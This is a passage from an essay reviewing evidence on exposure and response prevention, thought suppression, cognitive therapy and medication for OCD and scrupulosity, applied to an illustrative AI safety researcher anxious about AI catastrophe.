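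Giele's dissertation also includes the experiment closest to Dana's evenings of rehearsing arguments. Volunteers reasoned step by step from a neutral situation to an unlikely disaster, as someone might from a phone charger left in its socket to the death of their family. This made the disaster seem more credible to them. Giele had also expected it to make them less certain about the outcome, but uncertainty rose in every group, including those who had not reasoned this way. The reasoning therefore did not produce the extra doubt that the stove experiments would suggest.

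The increase in credibility may matter more for people who read about AI. A forecaster who works through a takeover scenario for the first time may learn that each step is plausible, and should perhaps raise her estimate of its probability. If her estimate is still rising the twentieth time she goes through the same steps, she should suspect that repetition is raising it, because she has found no new evidence. This is true whether the right estimate is 1% or 50%.

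Dana spends more time looking for evidence against the disaster than for evidence that it will happen. Gangemi, Tenore and Mancini (2019), in *Two Reasoning Strategies in Patients With Psychological Illnesses*, recorded 12 patients with OCD and 10 with panic attacks thinking aloud in therapy. Two therapists who did not know the hypothesis then classified the recordings. Ten of the 12 OCD patients looked for evidence against their fear when the subject was related to their OCD. Only one of them did so on ordinary worries such as money or work. Nine of the 10 panic patients looked only for evidence that the danger was real.

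One man with OCD got off a bus and felt that he had punched somebody, perhaps fatally. He told himself that the victim would have called for help and that the other passengers would have stopped him. Then he wondered whether nobody had noticed until it was too late. Dana goes through the same sequence of fear, reassurance and renewed doubt in the evenings.

Gangemi and colleagues did not assign anyone to argue with a fear, so we can't conclude from their recordings that arguing prolongs it. The two styles are also less distinct than they appear from those numbers. When 18 other patients with OCD read written examples, they recognized their own thinking in 98% of the passages that argued against a fear, but also in 74% of those that only built up a fear.

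None of these experiments tested whether rehearsing arguments about AI risk lowers a person's confidence in her conclusion. The idea that it does is an inference, and some evidence points the other way. People who answer the same factual question several times tend to become more confident in their answer, even when it is wrong. Reading repeatedly about the same misdeed tends to make it seem less bad, the opposite of what Dana's nights of reviewing her motives would suggest. The participants in these studies were not trying to prove anything to themselves, which could explain the difference but may not.

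### Responsibility and reassurance

Lopatka and Rachman (1995), in *Perceived responsibility and compulsive checking*, tested 30 people with OCD instead of students. They used a contract about who would answer for possible harm to raise and lower how responsible the patients felt for it. When the patients felt less responsible, their discomfort and urge to check fell significantly. The effects of making them feel more responsible were less clear, possibly because many already felt about as responsible as they could.

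This is good evidence for Salkovskis's theory, because the patients' urges changed with their responsibility while the household danger stayed the same. It also fits his account of why low odds of harm don't reassure people. According to *Are Responsibility Beliefs* (2015), people who believe it is their job to prevent a harm are likely to perform compulsions even when the harm is very improbable, and people with OCD tend to regard failing to prevent harm as morally equivalent to causing it.

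Simply Psychology's *Experimental Investigation of Responsibility, Reassurance & Compulsive Checking in OCD* reports mixed results from other experiments that changed people's responsibility, with different effects on anxiety, doubt, urges and actual checking. The contract is also hard to apply to AI. An experimenter can take the blame for an unlocked door, but nobody can credibly take the blame for human extinction on Dana's behalf. A colleague could take responsibility for a smaller decision, such as which of two projects to fund.

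Taking over someone's responsibility is also a form of reassurance. Hearing a friend say "If anything happens, it will be my fault" should bring relief. But if relief rewards asking, as the theories propose, a person who receives reassurance should ask again sooner or more often than one who doesn't, contrary to common sense. Lopatka and Rachman's result does not test this prediction, because it concerns how patients felt after the responsibility was transferred, not whether they later asked for another transfer.

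A proper test would randomly assign people to receive reassurance, a kind reply that does not answer the question, or no reply, and would count their requests over the following week. The test would need to last a week because every theory predicts that reassurance feels good at first. If the people who got a kind non-answer asked less often by the end of the week, that would be a better reason for friends to stop answering the question than the analogy with compulsive washing.

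### The word "apple"

In *Thought–action fusion as a causal factor in the development of intrusions*, Rassin, Merckelbach and colleagues (1999) gave volunteers a reason to fear a harmless thought. They attached 19 people to what looked like a machine for recording brain activity and told them it could detect when they thought of the word "apple". They said that thinking the word could give another person an electric shock, which the volunteer could stop by pressing a button. A comparison group heard only that the machine could detect the word. The machine could not read thoughts, and no one received a shock.

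The volunteers who believed in the shocks had more intrusive thoughts of apples and found them more unpleasant. This supports Rachman's theory that a thought becomes intrusive when a person believes it can do harm. But these volunteers had good reason to believe it, since a scientist had told them so. The experiment doesn't explain why some people come to believe their thoughts can do harm without being told.

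The apple experiment's story about shocks induced the likelihood form of thought-action fusion, whereas guilt in AI safety more often resembles the moral form. The review *Thought-action fusion* (2004) judged the evidence for the moral form to be less robust. The experiment is therefore of limited help with scrupulosity.

### The white bear

In 1987 Daniel Wegner and three colleagues asked students to speak their thoughts aloud for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever they thought of one. The students failed repeatedly. When they were later free to think of the bear, they thought of it more often than students who had been asked to think of it from the start, a result known as the rebound effect.

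Wegner explained the return of suppressed thoughts with two mental processes. One deliberately searches for something else to think about, which takes effort, while the other monitors for the unwanted thought with almost none. A student who avoids thinking about the bear by concentrating on a computer in the room also comes to associate the two, so the computer later reminds her of the bear. If she is stressed or busy, the search for distractions falters while the monitoring continues, and the thought may intrude even while she is trying to suppress it.

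The evidence that pushing a thought away always makes it worse is much weaker than many people assume when they cite the white bear experiment. A 2001 meta-analysis by Abramowitz, Tolin and Street, *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression*, found a small to moderate rebound in the unwanted thought after suppression. The rebound was no larger in people with clinical diagnoses, though few of the studies included such people. According to the textbook chapter *Emotion Regulation*, the analysis covered 28 studies, and the unwanted thought became less frequent during suppression itself.

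*Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2020) re-examined the rebound across 31 studies and found a small effect (*d* = 0.19, confidence interval 0.02 to 0.35). After a correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, the rebound was no longer distinguishable from zero. The correction is unreliable when studies differ as much as these did, so a small rebound may still exist.

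Results for the suppression period depended on whether people had other demands on them. When they had none, people who suppressed a thought had it far less often than people who were concentrating on it (*d* = −1.38), though this is a rather lenient comparison. When they also had to memorize a number, work under time pressure or tolerate pain, people who suppressed a thought had it somewhat more often than people who were trying to have it (*d* = 0.34).

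Dana may therefore succeed in putting extinction out of her mind during a meeting but fail at one in the morning, when she is exhausted and frightened. Ordering herself to fall asleep may also backfire. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which people trying to fall asleep as fast as possible took longer to do so than people trying to stay awake.

These results give only modest support to theories, such as Wells's, that attribute the problem to a person's efforts at control. The results are also easy to misapply to Szeth, who stopped answering the thought but did not try to push it away. The experiments in this meta-analysis compared people who pushed a thought away with people who concentrated on it, and neither group left the thought alone. They therefore don't show whether leaving it alone helps, which is a question for treatment trials.

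### An experiment on rehearsing arguments

Researchers could test the missing step with a modified version of the stove task. Each volunteer would read a short argument, judge whether its conclusion follows from its premises, and rate her confidence in that judgement from 0 to 100. Half the arguments should contain a planted mistake. A logician could mark each judgement right or wrong, which nobody can do for a judgement about whether AI will kill everyone.

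Some volunteers would get an argument about AI catastrophe, and others a dull one, such as whether a city should build a road tunnel. Some of the AI arguments should conclude that the risk is high and some that it is low. Next, everyone would rehearse an argument fifteen times by finding an objection, answering it and asking "what if?", much as Gangemi's patients did. Finally, the volunteers would judge their first argument again.

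| Group | Argument judged before and after | Argument rehearsed in between |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI catastrophe | The same one |
| 2 | AI catastrophe | Road tunnel |
| 3 | Road tunnel | The same one |
| 4 | Road tunnel | AI catastrophe |

If the stove results extend to reasoning, confidence will fall further in groups 1 and 3 than in groups 2 and 4, while the judgements stay about equally accurate. If confidence falls only in group 1, the subject matters as well as the repetition. If confidence rises, as it does when people keep answering the same factual question, therapists should stop telling clients that going over an argument makes them less sure of it. They would still have reasons to discourage the habit, including lost sleep and the relief that reinforces it.

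The researchers should also ask volunteers to estimate the risk, so that they can distinguish people who change their minds from people who lose confidence in an unchanged view. They should also measure mood and the urge to reread. Afterwards they could leave each volunteer alone for ten minutes with the text and some magazines, and count how often she returns to the text. Messaging volunteers the next morning would show whether any loss of confidence had lasted.

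For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5% threshold, the number of people needed is roughly

people per group = 16 / *d*²

Detecting an effect as large as the one found with the stove (*d* = 0.89) takes only about 20 people per group, about as many as van den Hout and Kindt had. Rehearsing arguments may well have a weaker effect. Detecting an effect of *d* = 0.4 would take 100 people who rehearse their own argument and 100 who rehearse the other one, or 50 in each row of the table. Testing whether the effect is 0.4 larger for AI than for the tunnel would take about 800 people in total.

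The researchers should test healthy volunteers first, since a task that imitates a compulsion could make someone with OCD worse. If the volunteers come to no harm, the researchers could repeat a shorter version with patients who are already in treatment and whose therapists agree. They should also recruit people who work on AI safety, because most students have never lost sleep over an argument about AI and may lose confidence in one simply because they are bored.

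## Trials of exposure and response prevention

Unlike experiments with virtual stoves, trials of exposure and response prevention (ERP) can show whether people recover when they give up their rituals, because giving them up is the core of the treatment. Clinical guidelines recommend ERP as the first psychological treatment for OCD, and researchers have tested it in dozens of trials.

Exposure and response prevention seems at first to suit Dana badly. A therapist who asks a patient to touch a doorknob without washing afterwards knows that the doorknob is harmless, but nobody knows whether AI is harmless. Whether this difference matters depends on what patients learn from an exposure, which in turn depends on exactly what they do.

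### What the patient does

Treatment usually starts with a record of what sets off the obsessions and how the person responds. For a week, Dana notes each trigger, the thought, the ritual and how long the ritual took. On Tuesday she records a headline about a new model at 11:10 p.m., the thought "this is it", and an hour and fifty minutes of rereading and questioning a chatbot. Her therapist also asks about rituals nobody else could see, and Dana says she silently lists the better-paid jobs she turned down whenever she thinks about her salary. When the therapist asks what she avoids, Dana admits that she no longer has lunch with a colleague who likes to discuss forecasts.

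Dana then rates how distressing it would be to face each trigger without performing the ritual, from 0 (no distress) to 100 (the worst she can imagine). She ranks the triggers by rating, starts with one in the low or middle range, and faces it on purpose without the ritual. She has to skip the ritual afterwards too, since reading a rebuttal at midnight would bring the same relief as reading it at six. Between sessions she repeats the exercise on her own, and she moves to a higher-rated trigger when the current one has become manageable.

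*Mechanisms of exposure and response prevention in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (Elsner, Jacobi and colleagues, 2022) reports on patients at a university clinic in Berlin who had 20 sessions, two a week. The early sessions covered goals, how OCD works and why exposure might help. The later ones lasted 100 minutes and included at least four exposures guided by the therapist. Patients' ratings of their own symptoms hardly changed before the first exposure and fell after it. The study had no control group, but the timing suggests that understanding OCD was not enough to reduce their symptoms.

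Mental rituals are harder to prevent than visible ones. A therapist can see whether a patient washes her hands, but Dana could look calm in front of the essay while silently refuting it. She lets the thought of extinction stay and doesn't answer it. Ordering herself not to think about it would be suppression, which tends to fail when people are tired or under pressure. When she notices she is halfway through a rebuttal, she drops it and goes back to the sentence that set it off. At first she may have to do this every minute or so.

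Clients can also develop new rituals during the exercise. Dana might tell herself that it is only an exercise, or ask the therapist whether other clients find it this hard, and a therapist who keeps answering is giving her reassurance. Someone who keeps herself alarmed out of a sense of duty has a different problem, because she could use frightening sentences to stay alarmed. A better exposure for her might be spending an afternoon at the swimming pool without reminding herself of the danger from AI.

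### A ladder for Dana

| Distress | What Dana does | What she leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Reads one headline about AI risk over lunch | Looking for a rebuttal |
| 40 | Hears her colleague's forecast and replies, "You may be right" | Asking how sure he is, or asking somebody else later |
| 50 | Reads the first page of the familiar essay and closes it | Finding the weak step |
| 60 | Goes to bed after a frightening announcement with her phone in the kitchen | Asking the chatbot, rehearsing arguments in the dark |
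| 70 | Takes a planned evening off while a task that can wait is unfinished | Making up the hours, reviewing whether she deserved the rest |
| 80 | Writes "I may have taken this job partly for the salary" and reads it aloud | Listing the jobs she turned down |
| 90 | Writes "we may not make it, and I may not have done enough" and then goes to dinner | Answering the sentence, apologizing for it, asking her friends whether it is true |

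The order reflects Dana's own ratings. A colleague with the same fears might find the headline easy and the evening off nearly impossible.

Suppose she reaches the last rung on a Thursday in the tenth week. She first writes down that she expects her distress to still be at 90 when the food comes, and that she won't be able to follow the conversation or get any work done on Friday. At half past six she writes the sentence by hand, reads it aloud slowly for ten minutes, leaves the paper on her desk and goes out.

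When the food comes, her distress is at 70. Twice she notices herself composing a reply to the sentence and stops. By dessert her distress is at 40 and she is arguing about a film. She sleeps badly, and on Friday she finishes a test plan at three o'clock instead of noon. She had correctly predicted an unpleasant evening and a slower next day, but she was wrong that she would be unable to function. She repeats the exercise the following week.

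The dinner matters as much as the sentence because it is what she would have done if she had not felt she had to settle the question first.

Dana's job complicates the exposure ladder because she still has to read arguments about catastrophe. She and her therapist could agree that she will read an essay at work when a decision depends on it, take notes, make the decision, and not reopen the essay unless something changes. Without a rule like this, she would have to work out each evening whether her reading counts as research, and that checking could itself become a ritual.

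People should do the exercises on the upper rungs with a therapist, not alone after reading about them. Elsner and colleagues excluded people in a severe depressive episode from their study. Anyone thinking about suicide needs urgent help with that before attempting anything like the last rung.

### Imaginal exposure and moral fears

Dana cannot expose herself to a real AI takeover, so some of her exposures have to be imagined. In imaginal exposure, a patient writes a first-person, present-tense account of what she fears, then reads it aloud or listens to a recording of it many times without performing rituals. Dana's account might describe an ordinary morning on which she reads that a system has escaped control and realizes that she will never find out whether her work could have made a difference. The account should stop there, because adding a paragraph in which other researchers regain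 control would be a way of rebutting her fear.

Moral fears need more care, because a careless therapist could ask a person to do something she believes is wrong. Exposure does not require Dana to skip a safety test, publish a dangerous result or write that she doesn't care who dies. Dana believes each sentence on her ladder may be true, so she does not have to lie either.

Mathews and Sarawgi make the same distinction for religious patients. A young person who repeats the Lord's Prayer until it feels right could practise praying in a new, conversational way, but asking them to pray to the universe would go against their beliefs. Mathews and Sarawgi consider the exposure ladder especially important in scrupulosity because building it forces everyone to separate the practices a religion requires from the compulsions. They also recommend asking the patient's family and religious leaders what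 is normal in their community.

Dana has no religious leader to ask. If she decides on a calm day, perhaps with a senior colleague, that she ought to work two evenings a week, she should write that down, because asking again every week would be reassurance seeking. Her exposure is then going home on the other three evenings.

Mathews and Sarawgi report that many therapists hesitate to use ERP for scrupulosity because they fear offending a patient's beliefs or cannot tell a belief from a compulsion. A therapist who knows nothing about AI may likewise be afraid to question a client's life's work, or may make light of the client's fear. Mathews and Sarawgi advise against humour with scrupulosity patients, although it has a place elsewhere in ERP, because it can leave them feeling ashamed and foolish.

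### Habituation and violated expectation

Psychologists have two main explanations of why exposure helps. According to the older one, emotional processing theory, exposure works through habituation, the decline in distress when a person stays with a trigger. Distress should fall during a session and peak lower in the next one. On this account, Dana should stay with the essay until she has calmed down.

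Inhibitory learning theory holds that exposure leaves the old association in place and adds a new one that competes with it. The new association forms when the outcome differs from what the person expected, so an exposure that surprises them can work even if their distress never falls. A therapist who favours this theory will ask Dana to write down her prediction before the exposure and then compare it with what happened.

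The two quantities are easy to calculate. Suppose that Dana does the 50-point exercise on a Monday and repeats it two days later:

| | Monday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Distress she expects at the end | 60 | 45 |
| Highest distress during the exercise | 65 | 50 |
| Distress at the end | 40 | 35 |

Habituation within Monday's session is 65 − 40 = 25 points. Habituation between the sessions is the fall in the peak, 65 − 50 = 15 points. On Monday she expected to finish at 60 but finished at 40, 20 points below her expectation.

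Elsner and colleagues collected these 0-to-10 ratings from 110 patients. Each patient did a medium-difficulty exposure for exactly 45 minutes and repeated it within four days. The therapists were told not to mention either theory.

Both theories received some support. Patients whose distress fell further during the first exposure had improved more on the Y-BOCS by session 20. Patients who finished the first exposure less distressed than they had expected were more likely to be in remission by then, and each point of difference roughly doubled the odds. For a patient with the group's average chance of remission, 15.5%, one extra point would raise it to about 27%. The patients who reached remission had finished the first exposure 1.8 points less distressed than they had expected, while the others had finished slightly more distressed than they had expected.

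This is limited evidence. Only 17 patients reached remission, and the statistical model used twelve variables to predict which ones, so a few patients could have changed the result. The second exposure showed the reverse relationship: patients who again finished less distressed than they expected were less likely to reach remission. Elsner and colleagues suggest that someone who overestimates her distress twice may not have learned from the first exposure. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the data. Since nobody assigned patients to be surprised, something else, such as motivation, could have caused both the surprise and the remission.

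### If the danger is real

Someone who takes AI risk seriously might object that ERP works by showing patients that nothing bad happens. In emotional processing theory, a patient who associates dirt with fatal disease learns to associate it with the absence of fatal disease. If Dana had to learn that advanced AI does not lead to extinction, the treatment would teach her something that may be false and that a safety researcher especially should not believe without evidence.

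Exposure cannot provide such evidence, as the objection says. If Dana reads a headline without looking for a rebuttal and no catastrophe has happened by the next morning, she has learned nothing about AI, and her therapist should not suggest that she has.

But many patients with ordinary OCD cannot test their fears this way either. Elsner and colleagues give the example of a fear of getting cancer in ten years. Other patients already know the feared event is unlikely, or feel only disgust and fear no event. Testing can also become a compulsion, as when a patient goes home to check whether the house is on fire. For these reasons, the study measured what patients expected to feel rather than what they expected to happen.

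Dana also has expectations of this kind, such as "I cannot bear not knowing" and "I will be unable to work". She can test both by tomorrow afternoon if she makes them precise. The first might become a prediction that her distress will stay above 80 until she looks something up, and the second that she will not finish the first page of a test plan before noon. Both predictions can turn out false even if the chance of catastrophe is 50%.

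Predictions can also turn out true. If Dana stares at the test plan all morning and writes nothing, she and her therapist have learned that the step was too hard, or that she needs to repeat the exercise before judging it. She should not have to pretend that it went well.

The Berlin study supports this answer only indirectly. It measured how distressed patients expected to be, not whether they thought they could tolerate the distress, and Elsner and colleagues recommend that future studies measure both. Its patients also had the usual range of OCD fears, so treating predictions about AI in the same way is an inference. The inference is reasonable because Dana is predicting her own reaction.

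A related worry is that a calmer researcher might work less hard on the problem. In ERP, Dana would give up only the acts that do nothing about the danger, and she would get back the two hours a night she spends on them. But the ERP trials did not measure effort on a cause the patient cares about, so she could keep a record of her working hours and finished projects during treatment and tell her therapist if they drop.

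ERP also doesn't require a researcher to debate AI risk again. Some therapists ask anxious clients to weigh the evidence for and against a fear. Spencer Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that this doesn't help people who have already thought hard about existential risk and concluded that it is serious. It could also interfere with exposure. Elsner and colleagues suggest that discussing a fear at length beforehand might make the patient expect the feared outcome less, leaving less room for surprise.

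### Why following the news is not exposure

Reading alarming stories about AI every day does not necessarily make someone less afraid, though Greenberg thinks many people half believe that it toughens them. Repeated exposure has not been enough for his friend with the fear of flying, who flies regularly but keeps his ritual of checking the weather.

The news reader does much the same. She sees a frightening headline, which could have been an exposure, but then performs a ritual by reading five more articles to find out how bad things are. In the easiest step of the exposure ladder, Dana reads one headline and goes back to her lunch.

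Dana still needs to know what is happening in her field. Greenberg subscribes to a service that sends him one news story a day, and suggests that people who work on AI choose a few sources they trust and ignore the rest. Someone who trusts that she will hear about anything important has less reason to keep looking. Dana should choose her sources once and keep them for a few months, because someone with OCD could easily spend every evening searching for better ones.

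### How many patients improve

The most widely cited figures come from *Cognitive behavioral treatments of obsessive-compulsive disorder* (Öst and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis of 37 trials. It found that 65% of patients in ERP responded, 50% had a clinically significant change and 19% dropped out, as reported in *Effects of Group‐Based CBT/ERP and ACT on Emotion Dysregulation, Sleep, Anxiety Sensitivity* (Nielsen, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026). A clinically significant change is usually one that is too large to be measurement noise and brings the patient's score into the healthy range, but definitions of both response and clinically significant change varied between trials.

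The results look less favourable when every trial is held to the same definition of recovery. *A clinical significance analysis of manualised psychological interventions for obsessive-compulsive disorder* (Rigby, Fisher and colleagues, 2021) did this with individual patients' scores from 24 trials of ERP and other psychological treatments. By the end of treatment, 32% of treated patients had recovered, compared with 3% of controls. Three to six months later, the figures were 38% and 21%, and only about 20% of patients had no symptoms then. The rise among controls may be partly because people on waiting lists often get treatment once the trial is over.

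Patients outside research trials seem to do at least as well as those in them. *Cognitive behavior therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder in routine clinical care* (Öst, Enebrink and colleagues, 2022) pooled 29 studies of CBT in ordinary clinics and found that 59% of patients were in remission after treatment and 57% at follow-up, an average of 15 months later. Only eight of the studies were randomized, and most had a considerable risk of bias. In Berlin, by contrast, 15.5% were in remission after 20 sessions, when many had not finished treatment. Their average Y-BOCS score had fallen from 24.2 to 18.5, a real improvement but still in the moderate range.

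The review *Dropout rates in exposure with response prevention for obsessive-compulsive disorder* found a dropout rate of 14.7% for ERP. Although ERP frightens patients on purpose, this rate was not statistically different from the rates for cognitive therapy and other comparison treatments. About 4% of patients refused ERP when it was offered, but that figure comes from only two studies and leaves out people who never make an appointment because they have heard what the treatment involves.

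### Control groups and researcher allegiance

These percentages do not show how much of the improvement is due to ERP. For that, Reid, Laws and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive behavioural therapy with exposure and response prevention*, pooled 36 randomized trials with 2,020 patients. The overall effect in favour of ERP was fairly large (*g* = 0.74), but it depended heavily on the comparison:

| ERP compared with | Trials | Effect (*g*) | Advantage in final Y-BOCS points |
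|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | 8 | 1.27 | 8.5 |
| Psychological placebo, such as relaxation training | 10 | 1.13 | 5.9 |
| Medication | 7 | 0.36 | 3.2 |
| Another active psychological treatment | 8 | −0.05 | −0.4 |

The remaining three trials used ordinary care as the comparison. The second row best indicates whether ERP does more than provide attention and hope. If Dana would have scored 21 after relaxation training, the average advantage would put her at about 15 after ERP.

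The last row shows that ERP did no better than the other active treatments in these trials, most of which were forms of cognitive therapy. The 2015 meta-analysis had found almost the same result, a difference of 0.07 between ERP and cognitive therapy. A patient who cannot face ERP, or cannot find a therapist who offers it, therefore has reasonable alternatives. Later trials have compared ERP directly with MCT and ACT.

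Patients on waiting lists improved by an average of 3.3%, while patients in the other comparison groups improved by 30.9%. Some people may put off getting better when they know help is coming in three months.

Reid and colleagues also looked at researcher allegiance, meaning the researchers' belief that one treatment is better. The effect size for ERP was 0.95 in the 28 trials with signs of allegiance and 0.02 in the eight trials without them. Taken alone, these results suggest that ERP works only when the researchers testing it already favor it.

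A less alarming possibility is that the 0.02 mostly shows ERP to be about as good as other treatments that work. Seven of the eight trials without suspected allegiance compared ERP with medication or another active treatment, but only eight of the other 28 did. Reid and colleagues suspected allegiance if the answer to any of four questions was yes, and one question was whether the researchers had described one of the treatments as a control condition. For a trial with a waiting list, the answer would nearly always be yes. To test whether allegiance also matters, researchers would have to compare trials that used the same kind of control group, and there are too few for that.

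Reid and colleagues judged only eight of the 36 trials to have a low risk of bias. Those eight had an average effect of 0.72, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 to 1.29, and fewer than 300 of their patients received ERP. The treatments also varied. An expert scored each trial's description of its therapy against good practice, for example on whether exposures were long, graded and regular, and the scores ranged from 4 to 34 out of 35. Some low scores may reflect poor reporting, but some trials may have tested rather different treatments under the name ERP.

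### Intensive treatment

Some clinics offer ERP over days or a few weeks instead of months. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Intensive cognitive behavioral therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder*, pooled 14 randomized trials with 786 patients who had OCD. They counted a treatment as intensive if it provided at least 12 hours of therapy within six weeks and relied mainly on ERP.

The effect was very large (1.74) compared with waiting lists and other minimal care, but only 0.17 and not statistically significant compared with other psychological treatments, mostly weekly CBT. Two trials compared intensive treatment with medication, but they were too small to show which was better. Zhu and colleagues rated the certainty of all these findings as very low, partly because results varied so much between trials and partly because the effects in small trials were suspiciously large.

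Intensive treatment therefore seems to produce about the same improvement sooner. This could suit a researcher who can take two weeks off more easily than twelve weekday afternoons, or who wants to recover before starting a new post. Trials with more hours of therapy per week tended to show larger effects, but they differed in other ways too, so their results are a poor reason to choose the most demanding programme available.

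In four of the trials, relatives of patients in intensive treatment were accommodating the patients' rituals less by the end of treatment than relatives in the comparison groups. In the two of these trials with a later follow-up, the difference was no longer statistically significant. If the same is true of colleagues, they might need reminding after a few months that they agreed not to answer when a returning researcher asks whether everything will be all right.

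### Medication alone and with ERP

The usual drugs for OCD are selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), a common type of antidepressant. Clomipramine, an older antidepressant, also works but tends to have worse side effects. Neither treatment requires the patient to change her mind about AI or a therapist to understand it.

The best-known comparison is Foa, Liebowitz and colleagues (2005), *Randomized, Placebo-Controlled Trial of Exposure and Ritual Prevention, Clomipramine, and Their Combination*. Among adults who started treatment, Foa and colleagues reported response rates of 62% for intensive ERP, 42% for clomipramine, 70% for the combination and 8% for placebo. Among those who completed treatment, the rates were 86%, 48%, 79% and 10%.

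The combination did better than ERP alone among everyone who started treatment but worse among those who finished, so the trial does not clearly show that adding clomipramine helped. The response rate for ERP alone was 62% among those who started and 86% among those who finished. If nobody who left early counted as a responder, about 28% of the people who started ERP did not finish. The 62% figure is more relevant to someone deciding whether to begin, because it includes people who left early.

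The order in which a patient adds treatments seems to matter. Mao, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of exposure and response prevention combined with pharmacotherapy*, found that patients who had ERP as well as medication finished 6.6 Y-BOCS points lower than patients who had medication alone, and the advantage remained at follow-up. Evidence for adding an SSRI to ERP came from only two trials with 70 patients. The average benefit was 2.7 points, but the result was compatible with anything from slight harm to a benefit of more than 6 points.

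ERP is a good next step for patients whom an SSRI has helped only partly. Doctors sometimes add the antipsychotic risperidone for these patients. According to Columbia Psychiatry's *Understanding OCD*, clinicians had been wary of using ERP with severely ill or depressed patients, but a randomized trial found it more effective than risperidone across all the patient characteristics examined.

Researchers have also tried to strengthen what patients learn from exposure by adding D-cycloserine, a drug that had helped animals unlearn fear. In ten trials with 628 patients, Mao and colleagues found practically no difference between ERP with D-cycloserine and ERP with a placebo.

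Two facts complicate the comparison between drugs and therapy. In 64% of the trials that Reid and colleagues pooled, patients could keep taking medication, so many people in the "ERP" groups were having both treatments. And one trial of 49 patients went against the general pattern. ERP combined with the SSRI sertraline was best after 16 weeks, but sertraline alone was best and least expensive after a year. One of Reid's co-authors led this trial, and it is too small to outweigh the rest, but few trials have followed patients on both treatments for that long.

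Either ERP or an SSRI would be a sensible start for Dana, and the choice can depend on side effects, cost and which she can get first. If she already takes medication, she should not stop it or change the dose without talking to whoever prescribes it.

### Outcomes in scrupulosity

There is much less evidence on ERP for guilt and moral doubt. Mathews and Sarawgi recommend ERP for scrupulosity, as for other forms of OCD, but note that few studies have examined the treatment of scrupulosity in young people. The recommendation is based largely on trials of OCD in general, and the meta-analyses above do not give separate results for scrupulous patients.

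Those trials can't have included many people whose main problem was scrupulosity. If that describes 5% of people with OCD, a trial of 60 patients would contain about three, and even the 1,005 patients who received ERP in the trials that Reid and colleagues pooled would include only about 50. Up to a third might have had some scrupulous symptoms, but their total Y-BOCS scores could have improved entirely because of changes in other symptoms, such as handwashing.

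There are reasons to expect somewhat worse results for scrupulous patients. They tend to have poorer insight into their symptoms, and some believe the symptoms make them better people. A person who thinks her nightly review of her motives keeps her honest has less reason to give it up than someone who is tired of checking the stove. Therapists who are nervous about their patients' beliefs may also choose exposures that are too easy.

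On the other hand, the procedure does not obviously need changing. Someone who fears hell and someone who fears that she is a hypocrite can both predict how distressed they will be if they leave the question open, and then test the prediction. Mathews and Sarawgi also cite evidence that tying exposures to a patient's values can increase motivation and quality of life. Dana might find it easier to leave her motives unexamined for an evening if she does it to be good company at her sister's birthday.

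Measuring the difference would take a large study. Suppose that 65% of other patients respond to ERP but only 50% of scrupulous patients do. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, researchers would need about 170 patients in each group. If scrupulosity is the main problem for 5% of people with OCD, researchers would have to screen about 3,400 patients to find 170 scrupulous ones. That is more than the combined number of participants in the 36 trials that Reid and colleagues found. It would be easier for teams that have already run trials to release their scrupulous patients' results separately, so that somebody could pool them.

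## Trials of cognitive, inference-based and metacognitive therapy

Cognitive therapy, in which therapists reason with patients about their beliefs, has done about as well as ERP in treating OCD, which suggests that argument can sometimes help with obsessions. Ougrin (2011), in *Efficacy of exposure versus cognitive therapy in anxiety disorders*, pooled five randomized trials that compared the two treatments in OCD and found no significant difference at the end of treatment (290 patients) or at the longest follow-up (181 patients).

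The five trials, led by van Oppen (1995), van Balkom (1998), Cottraux and McLean (both 2001) and Whittal (2005), all measured severity with the Y-BOCS. Patients started with average scores between 22 and 29.

| Trial | Cognitive therapy, end | Exposure, end | Cognitive therapy, follow-up | Exposure, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van Oppen | 13.3 | 17.3 | none | none |
| van Balkom | 13.5 | 17.1 | 11.0 | 11.1 (6 months) |
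| Cottraux | 12.5 | 12.1 | 13.6 | 17.4 (1 year) |
| McLean | 16.1 | 13.2 | 17.3 | 12.8 (2 years) |
| Whittal | 10.6 | 10.4 | 10.3 | 11.2 (2 years) |

The pooled trials disagree somewhat. Cognitive therapy finished about 4 points ahead in two trials and 3 points behind in McLean's, where the gap had grown to 4.5 points two years later. McLean and colleagues treated patients in groups, and a therapist may find it hard to follow eight people's beliefs at once. Whittal and colleagues treated patients individually and found almost no difference.

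These trials do not show that talking alone is enough, because Ougrin accepted trials in which cognitive therapists also used behavioural experiments, where a patient does something to test a belief. For example, a patient might leave the stove unchecked to find out whether she can cope, which is similar to an ERP exercise.

### What cognitive therapists argue about

Cognitive therapists who specialize in OCD mostly don't debate the thoughts that Dana argues with herself about at night. *Inference-Based Cognitive Therapy* (Aardema, 2026) notes that guides to cognitive therapy for OCD have long discouraged therapists from disputing an obsession's content, because this can work much like reassurance. The therapist instead discusses how responsible the patient feels and what she thinks it means to have had the thought.

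Therapists often use a pie chart to examine a patient's sense of responsibility. Suppose Dana feels she would bear 30% of the blame for an AI catastrophe. Her therapist asks her to list everyone else whose decisions would have contributed, such as the executives and engineers who built the system, their investors, legislators, and the few thousand other people who work on safety. Dana gives each group a slice and leaves her own for last, when the remaining slice will probably be too thin to draw.

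Dana can do this exercise without changing her estimate of the danger, because her slice is just as thin whether the chance of catastrophe is 10% or 50%. She may still have a duty to do her share, but she will find it harder to believe that the outcome depends on whether she takes Thursday evening off.

According to the Dutch trial protocol *Metacognitive therapy versus exposure and response prevention for obsessive-compulsive disorder*, cognitive therapists can also use the chart to compare a patient's estimate of a probability with a more realistic one. This use suits her less well, because a therapist who tried it with AI risk would be arguing about forecasts again.

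A therapist can examine the meaning of a thought in a similar way. If Dana is ashamed of wishing that the catastrophe would come soon and be over with, the therapist might ask what she would think of a colleague who admitted to the same wish. She would probably think the colleague was exhausted. They can then discuss why she judges herself by a different standard.

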